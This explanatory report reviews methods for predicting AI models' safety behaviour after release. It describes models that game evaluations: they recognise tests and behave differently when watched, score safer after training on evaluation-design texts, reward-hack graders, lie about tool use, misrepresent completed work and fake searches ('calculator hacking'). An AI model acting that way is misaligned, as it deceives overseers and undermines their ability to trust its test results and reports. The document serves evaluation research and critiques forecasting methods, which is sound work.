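Nayan and colleagues compared six measures related to evaluation awareness and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. With data from only 32 to 36 models, they could have missed some moderate relationships. But the correlation between spotting tests in chat transcripts and spotting them in the reformatted prompts was -0.18, so there was no sign of a shared ability. A developer who reports that a model has "low evaluation awareness" should therefore say which measure they used.

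Models that were better at spotting tests changed their behaviour less when the researchers reworded the context of a harmful request. This was the only significant correlation, and it was strong (-0.79). It is evidence against the fear that the models best at detecting tests also adjust most to them. The correlation held after adjustment for model size, but all 37 models were fairly small, and larger ones may differ.

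### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested. When *Value Leakage* added such a note to every prompt, almost all the models showed less of the bias the paper measured. This shows that the note changes behaviour, but a model may respond differently when it works out for itself that it is being tested.

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different descriptions of the situation. With no description, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests on average. They complied with 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and with 12.2% when told that the situation was real. If the models had behaved well only for testers, telling them the situation was real should have raised compliance. A simpler explanation is that both statements made the models more cautious.

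In other experiments, researchers insert or remove remarks about testing in the model's reasoning and observe what the model does next. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews this work and calls the evidence mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect on open reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark.

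The results may conflict partly because a model can suspect different kinds of test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated a model's remarks that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user was testing its limits. When Qwen3-32B took the test to be about ability, its rate of compliance with the requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher. In a similar case in *SayDo*, a model controlling a robot reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* also notes that models may comply more readily when harmful requests seem to have no real consequences.

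A correlation between suspecting a test and behaving safely can have more than one explanation. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, or the most obviously dangerous tasks may have both looked like tests and been the easiest to refuse. The researchers concluded that suspecting a test did not appear to influence outcomes systematically.

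Researchers can also alter the internal activity associated with awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk that discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports that the model less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved more when the company suppressed features linked to fake or suspicious content. This is some of the strongest evidence that awareness improves test results, but those features might also help a model notice real wrongdoing, so suppressing them could cause misbehaviour for reasons unrelated to tests. Nayan and colleagues found the opposite effect in one small Llama model, where attacks succeeded more often when they pushed the model's internal activity towards "evaluation".

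Evaluation awareness can change test results, and the size and direction of the change depend on the model and the test. The problem may be growing. According to Bharadwaj's summary on the Alignment Forum, the research company Goodfire and AISI found that newer open models mention being tested more often and that this inflates their safety scores. Developers can give models less reason to suspect a test by replaying real conversations.

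### Training towards the test

A model can learn to do well in tests without becoming equally safe elsewhere, even if nobody intends it. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026), researchers wrote artificial documents about seven typical features of evaluations and trained three families of models on about 106 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this text. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, they did so without any stated awareness of being tested.

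Researchers publish a great deal about how they design safety tests, and developers train models on public text that may include this work. A model could therefore learn during ordinary training to recognise a safety test and behave more safely in it than in use. A higher benchmark score alone cannot show whether a model has become safer in conversations that don't resemble a test.

Safety training can raise the same doubt. Schoen and colleagues (2025) studied models trained not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When the researchers added reasoning about being evaluated, the models took fewer covert actions. Some of the training's apparent benefit may therefore have come from the models recognising the test. The rest could be real, which is a reason to measure the effect in more natural settings rather than dismiss the training.

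Another problem is reward hacking, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning earns its reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by changing the program that checks the answer. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that models may learn such strategies in training and then exploit loopholes in automatically graded tests. The score would then overstate how useful the model is in real work, where customers notice that the task is unfinished.

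### Mistakes by the grader

Even if a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, the grader may misclassify its replies. Nayan and colleagues graded responses to harmful requests twice, first with a keyword-matching program and then with a language model. Of 140 comparisons, one showed a significant effect of describing the situation differently when graded by keywords, and 21 did when graded by the language model. Telling the model that the situation was real lowered measured compliance by 0.6 points under keyword grading and by 5.8 points under language model grading. A team using only the keyword program would probably have concluded that the description made no difference.

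The language model was small and cheap, so it may be wrong too. Evaluators can find out by checking a sample by hand. In the medical trial, Bean and colleagues compared their scoring program with 200 answers that people had scored, and found that it wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two. Few of the other studies here offer such a direct check. Filters in live products make similar errors. OpenAI has acknowledged that harmful content sometimes got through because its classifier underestimated the severity.

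### Which way the gap runs

Tests built from hard cases, such as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, tend to overstate failure. A model that fails 10% of these prompts will probably fail far less than 10% of the time in ordinary use.

Tests that supply all the facts in one neutral message tend to understate how often failures occur in use, because people forget symptoms, insist on mistaken beliefs and talk for hours. In the medical trial, the models alone failed to name a relevant condition in about 5% of cases, while participants using them failed in more than 65%.

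The same score can also be too low for some people and too high for others. Kempermann and colleagues found that a grader that wasn't given a client's profile was slightly too strict for people with low vulnerability and too lenient for those with high vulnerability. An average over all users could look accurate while hiding the risk to the people most likely to be harmed.

The same test can overstate some failures and miss others. Suppose a developer collects difficult prompts about suicide and sends each at the start of a new conversation. The result would overstate how often the model mishandles a typical message on the subject, and it would miss failures that appear only after hundreds of messages. To find out which error is larger, the developer has to compare the score with how the released model behaves.

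## Turning a test score into an expected rate in use

Before a developer can compare a test score with the released model's behaviour, it has to work out what the score predicts. The basic calculation is short:

expected failures = number of uses × share of uses that raise the risk × failure rate on those uses

Suppose people have 10 million conversations a month with a chatbot, one in a thousand involves self-harm, and the model mishandles 2% of those. The developer should expect 10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 200 mishandled conversations a month. This is an average, so the actual number will vary. If a million uses each carry a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the expected number of failures is one, but there is about a 37% chance of none.

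The number of uses has to be in the same unit as the failure rate. A test that scores single replies gives a rate per reply. Multiplying that rate by the number of conversations would usually underestimate the number of failures, because a conversation can contain dozens of replies.

The share of risky uses has to cover the same kind of request as the test. A filter for mentions of suicide will also catch students writing about *Romeo and Juliet*, while the test may consist entirely of messages from people in crisis. The share can also change after release, for instance if people learn that a new model will help with something the previous one refused.

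The failure rate has to come from prompts about as difficult as the ones users send, and from a system with the same safeguards as the deployed one. A rate from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts would make the forecast too high. The formula also leaves out failures in all other uses. If the chatbot in the example fails in one of every 100,000 remaining conversations, there will be about 100 failures on top of the expected 200.

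### A published calculation, corrected

Yu and colleagues demonstrate this method with Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. For each type of harmful content, they calculate:

expected frequency per query = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark of 5,694 prompts based on eight government regulations and 16 company policies. The prevalence figures come from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of more than a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT through a free website. Prevalence is the share that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged in each category.

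The table gives the published results and two recalculations, all per million queries. The first recalculation uses the refusal rates in the paper's main table, and the second uses those in its appendix.

| Category | Refusal rate in main table | Prevalence | Published result | Recalculated from main table | Recalculated from appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 10 | 11 | 11 |
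| Hate | 0.951 | 0.14% | 70 | 69 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.79% | 11,500 | 1,533 | 1,201 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5.93% | 1,200 | 9,014 | 11,504 |

The published results for violence and sexual content do not follow from the formula. Using the refusal rates printed beside them, the formula gives about 1.5 per thousand queries for violence and 9 for sexual content. The discrepancy arises because the main table swaps the two categories' refusal rates as well as their results. The appendix shows that Haiku refused 80.6% of the sexual requests and 84.8% of the violent ones. The main table therefore makes violent content appear nearly ten times as frequent as sexual content, when the reverse is true.

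The correction supports Yu and colleagues' main point. Haiku's refusal rates for the two categories differ by only about four percentage points, but the expected frequencies differ almost tenfold, mainly because sexual content was far more common in WildChat. The calculation counts failures without weighing their severity, so self-harm is not necessarily the least important category, even though its figure is low.

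The prevalence figures are the weakest part of the estimate. *WildChat* acknowledges that the website's anonymity may have attracted people who wanted toxic content, and that many users probably worked in IT or found the link on Reddit. The same moderation tool flagged only 0.08% of ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to share, as sexual. Using that figure would lower the estimate for sexual content from about 11,500 per million queries to about 155. The ShareGPT figure may be too low, since people are unlikely to publish their most embarrassing chats, but the true prevalence for another product could lie almost anywhere between the ShareGPT and WildChat figures.

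Datasets differ less in their overall toxicity. *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection of shared conversations, reports that 2.9% of users' messages are toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection. A developer with its own traffic data can get a better estimate from that data than from any of these datasets.

The two inputs also measure different things. The moderation tool may flag an ordinary love scene, while AIR-Bench consists of requests for content that a regulation or company policy restricts. Haiku's refusal rate on AIR-Bench may therefore differ from its refusal rate on the flagged WildChat messages, which people had written to a different company's model. Yu and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration, not a precise estimate of risk.

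### From failures to consequences

Yu and colleagues extend the calculation to expected annual damages from copyright claims against a hypothetical company with about 3.65 million queries a year. They multiply the number of queries by the share that are jailbreaks (1%), GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on copyright jailbreaks in a benchmark (0.6%), the chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit (0.2%) and typical damages ($31,591). The product is about $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000.

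Each extra step in the estimate adds another guess. The estimate uses the share for jailbreaks of every kind because there was no figure for how many concern copyright. The figure for damages is an average on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of very large awards. An expected loss requires the ordinary average, which is higher when a few awards run into the millions.

Yu and colleagues also apply the method to newer models in a small test of mental-health advice for American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time. But they estimate that Sol has about 46,200 relevant interactions a month and Sonnet about 2,300, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. After weighting for severity and the quality of the replies, they estimate 14 times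 as much potential harm from Sol as from Sonnet.

That total is relevant to a regulator deciding which product to examine first. For a parent choosing between the two, the potential harm per interaction is more useful, and it is about 50% higher for Sonnet in the same figures. Both comparisons are uncertain because the number of interactions depends on an assumed frequency of use, and the automated grader agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 replies.

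### What a clean test can prove

If a model passes every item in a test, the developer can calculate the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with that result and use it in the formula. A rate of zero would be too optimistic because it would predict no failures however many people use the model.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. When *n* is large, the bound is approximately −ln(0.05)/*n*, or 3/*n*.

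Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for studies with more than 30 participants in which nobody had a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives a general formula for other confidence levels. At 99%, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3/10,000, or 300 failures per million uses. Lowering the bound to one per million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. The true rate could be much lower than the bound, or even zero, so the bound is not a prediction. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make a side effect not observed in trials look more common than it is.

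A developer can get a tighter bound by testing only the risky uses. Suppose the 10,000 clean tests were a random sample of the self-harm conversations in the earlier example. The 0.03% bound would then apply only to the 10,000 self-harm conversations each month, allowing about three failures among all 10 million conversations.

These estimates depend on random sampling from real use. If a model fails in 5% of very long conversations and never in shorter ones, and very long conversations make up 1% of use, it would fail 500 times per million conversations. A test of 10,000 short conversations would show no failures, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the rate was below 300 per million. Testing a million short conversations would lower that bound to three per million without making it any more accurate.

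For the same reason, no number of clean runs in OpenAI's test with the forbidden target could have ruled out the attacks that GPT-6 Astra made in AISI's exercises.

Repeating the same prompts also adds less information than running new ones. A developer that runs 100 prompts 100 times each gets 10,000 results but samples only 100 situations. If it sees no failures, the upper bound on the share of situations in which the model reliably fails is closer to 3/100 than to 3/10,000.

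The upper bound also depends on how well the grader detects failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*. Unusually difficult prompts can make the bound too high, but only if they include the situations that cause failures in real use.

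### Looking where failures cluster

Measuring a very low failure rate takes even more tests than showing that it is below a given limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that a developer would need about 10 million random trials to measure a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate.

They found a more efficient method for arithmetic problems, which they generated by changing the names and numbers in fixed templates. Failures clustered on a few values. In one template, about 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

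Their program begins with random problems, records which values appear in the failures, and then chooses those values more often. It corrects for this with importance sampling, which weights each failure by the problem's original probability divided by its new one. A failure on a problem that the program has made 50 times as likely therefore counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

In the best case, the method needed 1/156 as many runs as random testing for the same precision. It also revealed differences that an ordinary benchmark would miss. On one template, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614%. However, Kim and colleagues reported only templates on which they had seen enough failures. Maths problems also have correct answers to check, and harmful conversations are harder to describe with a short list of variables.

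### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries

A chatbot that answers a prompt safely once may answer it harmfully on a later attempt, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests.

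Mistakes by the automated grader could account for some of this increase. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, the model would appear to fail at least once on about 63% of the requests even if every reply were safe.

These small probabilities contain information that a pass or fail mark discards. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses them to predict how a model will behave over many more queries than a developer can test. The developer first samples perhaps 1,000 queries of the expected kind and estimates each one's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Most queries have a negligible chance, so the forecast uses only the ten highest probabilities.

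The next step converts each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Jones and colleagues found that among the highest scores, the share of queries that reach a given score tends to follow a straight line:

log(share of queries scoring at least ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The developer fits *a* and *b* to the ten points and extends the line. To predict the probability for the most dangerous query among 100,000, the developer finds the score that only one query in 100,000 should reach and converts that score back into a probability.

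For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds once in 1,000,000 attempts and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The number of zeros in the attempt count has fallen by a third, from six to four. If the straight-line trend continues, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore succeed about once in 60 attempts, although the highest rate in the developer's test was once in 10,000.

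The forecast can also give the chance of at least one failure across the whole deployment, which may be high even if no single query is especially likely to cause one. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities of failure on the individual queries, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions on how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from small samples of these queries and checked the forecasts against much larger samples.

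Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes and models, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

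Underestimates matter most for safety, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that overestimates create false alarms and misdirect auditing effort.

Most of the forecasts estimated how likely the model was to write one fixed harmful sentence, a probability that researchers can calculate without generating thousands of replies. In a smaller and more realistic check, the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

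The researchers checked the method only against more queries from the same generator, so these results show that it can extrapolate to a larger number of similar queries, but not that it can predict failures after release. Once a model is released, attackers change their approach when it refuses, and ordinary users find new uses for the model. The largest deployments in the study were also only about 1,000 times the size of the test, while a popular chatbot may receive billions of queries a day.

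### Sampling from an unsafe copy

When a query makes a model misbehave only once in 10,000 attempts, estimating its elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by sampling from a version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correcting the estimate for the change.

The researchers record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and calculate the average difference. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it writes makes harmful replies more likely. They keep the altered model similar to the original by blending the two models' word probabilities and letting the original finish a reply that the altered one began.

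A grader then identifies the harmful replies, and each one is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 100 of 500 replies are harmful and each was 1,000 times as likely under the altered model. The original model's estimated failure rate is (100/500) × (1/1,000), or 2 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of 10,000 ordinary samples per query. The two generally matched, and the new method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the researchers left out queries that never failed in the ordinary samples, so the comparison does not test the lowest estimates. One of these was five in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by brute-force sampling.

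The wording of a request greatly affected the chance of a harmful reply. The researchers had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. The failure rate on one wording of a question is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for everyone who asks it.

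To forecast risk on new queries, the researchers randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewritten requests to a test set and used it to predict the highest risk in the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but this was a fairly easy check because the larger set was little more than twice the size of the test set. Also, if the researchers assigned each rewritten version separately, versions of the same request would have appeared in both sets.

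The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering.

### Rare failures in closed models

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures from a model's replies alone. The program sends the model a batch of random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme results, and generates similar prompts whose results are at least as extreme. It repeats this until enough replies cross a chosen threshold, then multiplies the shares kept in each round by the share of the final batch that crossed. If it keeps the most extreme tenth three times and a quarter of the final batch crosses the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 ×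 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25, or one in 4,000.

Eshra and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, in some cases with as few as 200 prompts. In the two commercial models, they measured excessively long output, which wastes computing power but is much easier to score than dangerous advice. The prompts were sequences of word fragments selected at random, so they were unlike the messages people send. The researchers therefore present their probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often a failure occurs in deployment. Replaying real conversations with a new model gives more realistic prompts, but they point out that this method becomes imprecise when failures are very rare.

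## Forecasting behaviour by replaying real conversations

In deployment simulation, a developer takes past conversations with a released chatbot, has an unreleased model write new replies, and counts how often those replies break the developer's rules. Using real conversations means the developer doesn't have to guess what people will ask the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests this method on models in the GPT-5 series and compares the forecasts with the models' behaviour after release.

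### From old conversations to a forecast

The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It removes everything after each chosen message, and the new model writes the next reply. For example, if a user's sixth message asked about a tax form, the new model receives the conversation through that question and answers it.

An automated audit next searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer has not yet listed. The developer adds any that matter to its list, then freezes the instructions for the language model that grades replies in each category. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast for that category. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and checks whether it had missed any important category, whether each rate rose or fell as forecast, and how close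 each forecast came to the observed rate.

The researchers write X → Y for replies by model X to conversations that people had with model Y. The forecast for GPT-5.4, which used conversations with its predecessor GPT-5.2, rests on this approximation:

rate(5.4 → 5.2) ≈ rate(5.4)

The right side is the rate when people talk to GPT-5.4 itself. The two sides should match if people send the new model similar requests and the replay reproduces the real product's conditions.

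Each replay produces only one reply, so it can't show what the user would have said next. A more flattering model might draw someone into a long conversation that the old model would never have had. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

### The data

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It also excluded several kinds of conversation, including temporary chats, those from business accounts and those with attached files, so the results may not hold for all ChatGPT use, particularly if people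 prefer temporary chats for requests they would rather not have on record.

The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as sexual content, help with violence and encouragement of emotional reliance. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing search results or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation.

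The researchers judged the forecasts by comparing them with two alternatives. One used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, and the other assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

### Challenging Prompts as a predictor

GPT-5 failed nearly the same share of the Challenging Prompts on self-harm (5.1%) as on sexual content (5.4%). In real use, however, the graders flagged replies for sexual content about 12 times as often as for self-harm (69.4 versus 5.6 per 100,000 replies). No single multiplier could therefore convert both test scores into the rates found in real use.

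The test could still be useful if its scores rose and fell with the real rates. The researchers checked this for nine categories of forbidden content and three changes of model, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The last row and the row for smaller changes are recalculated from the published results.

| Cases | Number | Simulation forecast the right direction | Challenging Prompts did |
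|---|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Real rate changed by less | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All cases | 27 | 20 | 16 |
| All cases except extremism | 24 | 17 | 16 |

OpenAI emphasises the large changes, where simulation was right 92% of the time and Challenging Prompts 54%. Large changes matter more for a release decision, and some of the small ones may be noise. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it can't restrict its forecasts to them.

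Simulation leads by four cases overall, and three of them are from extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test forecast no change each time, and the researchers counted this as wrong. That is reasonable, because a test that every model passes cannot predict a rise. The fault is in one set of prompts that had become too easy, though, and harder prompts might have corrected it. Without extremism, simulation still leads on the large changes, with nine of ten right against seven. For GPT-5.4, the only model whose forecasts the researchers fixed before seeing the results, each method was right in seven of nine categories.

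### How close the forecast rates were

OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. Over 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

These figures sound better than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and any forecast that gets this order roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

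The table shows nine of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies. The GPT-5.2 rate is also the no-change forecast.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Simulation forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
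| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled between the two models, and simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. A developer who saw that forecast before release would have had good reason to investigate.

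The rate of emotional reliance rose to about two and a half times its GPT-5.2 level, while the forecast was for a slight fall. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. This was about 21 times as common as forecast. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* acknowledges that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

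All five forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were too low. In a safety forecast, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

### The formal comparisons

The researchers had registered in advance the hypothesis that simulation would beat the no-change forecast. They scored both with the binomial negative log-likelihood. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader flags *K* of *N* replies, the penalty is:

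−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]

A forecast receives a small penalty if it made the observed count likely. Frequent behaviours tend to affect the average penalty most. Simulation's forecast for lying about tools improved its score a great deal, but its forecast for fabricated facts, which was less than half the real rate, worsened the score by slightly more.

Simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The one-sided test gave p = 0.66, which does not support the hypothesis. OpenAI points out that simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours simulation because it includes only categories where the no-change forecast is wrong by at least that factor. Simulation was closer in only three of the other nine categories.

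To get rates from Challenging Prompts, the researchers fitted a line for each category:

log(rate in use) = α log(failure rate on the test) + β

They estimated α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so each line was fitted to three points. When GPT-5.4 passed every prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, such as fraud, the line for that category forecast 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. Simulation forecast 12.0, and the observed rate was 11.4. Simulation had the lower penalty in six of nine categories (p = 0.047).

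This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers revised the forecasts and the analysis. They registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. They first looked at the results the next day, and then found two mistakes that had favoured simulation. One was in the Challenging Prompts estimates, and the other was a copying error in the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, which they had entered as 74 instead of 267.7.

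| Version | p-value against no change | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before anyone saw the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers state that the final win over Challenging Prompts is not confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they made before release did not significantly beat either alternative. To their credit, they published all three versions, so readers can see how much the conclusion depended on small errors in the inputs.

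### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product or because people bring different conversations to the new model. The researchers separated these causes by also having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations in the replay software. The total error is the product of two ratios:

rate(5.4) / rate(5.4 → 5.2) = [rate(5.4) / rate(5.4 → 5.4)] × [rate(5.4 → 5.4) / rate(5.4 → 5.2)]

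In the first bracket, the model and the conversations are the same, so a ratio far from 1 points to a fault in the replay. In the second, the model and the software are the same, so only the conversations differ. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1, the errors partly cancel.

Most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since changed it. This is encouraging because software problems are easier to fix than errors caused by changes in what people ask. But the 2.5 figure was calculated for a forecast that had already failed, so only new forecasts can show whether the fix worked.

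The forecast also depends on which conversations are replayed. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI changes its instructions to the model during a release. The researchers sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but they now think the most recent conversations would probably have worked better. The variation also makes the check after release harder to interpret, since a rate can rise in the month a new model arrives for reasons unrelated to the model.

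### Finding failures nobody had listed

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI did not know to look for it. When the researchers audited a simulation of that release, they found the behaviour. This is an advantage over a fixed test, but the evidence is a single success in a retrospective analysis, with a fairly common behaviour.

The audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment in GPT-5.4. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. They assume that the audit catches every new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, but one past success is weak evidence for that assumption.

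OpenAI does not expect its replay experiments to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling, as the methods for rare failures do. That would not help with a danger that arises only when a model gains a new ability and people start using the model in new ways.

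### Whether models recognise the replay

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tested whether replaying real conversations makes a model less likely to suspect a test. It compared real use of GPT-5.2, a simulation in which GPT-5.2 responded to conversations from its own users, and several ordinary tests. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified the conversation as a test, the model's written reasoning mentioned being in a test, or the model engaged in metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it.

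| | Real use | Simulation | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38 | 5.12 | 99.99 | 100 |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018 | 0.007 | 26.80 | 1.20 |
| Metagaming | 0.12 | 0.076 | 61.87 | 76.03 |

Simulation was far closer to real use than the ordinary tests were on every measure. The copy of GPT-5.2 recognised tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved schoolwork or people trying out the model.

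The 26.80% figure is less typical than it appears because most of it comes from one sabotage test. That test supplied more than half of the samples, and the reasoning mentioned a test in 43.68% of them. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the reasoning never mentioned a test, although the separate copy classified nearly every transcript as one. The low rates in the simulation therefore do not rule out that the model recognised a test without saying so.

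The experiment was also an easy test of the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a real release, the new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice that it didn't write them. OpenAI later found very little metagaming in simulations of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests this is not a serious problem so far.

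### Agents that use tools

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, for instance to read files, run programs or contact other computers. The replay has to supply a result for each call. If the developer lets an unreleased model act on live systems, the replay could cause the damage it is supposed to forecast. Blocking the tools would prevent this, but the model will then behave differently than it would in real work.

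OpenAI's answer was to have a language model play the part of the tools. The researchers took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4. They replayed them with GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.4 invented the tool results. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that a repeated command could get its original result, including any failure
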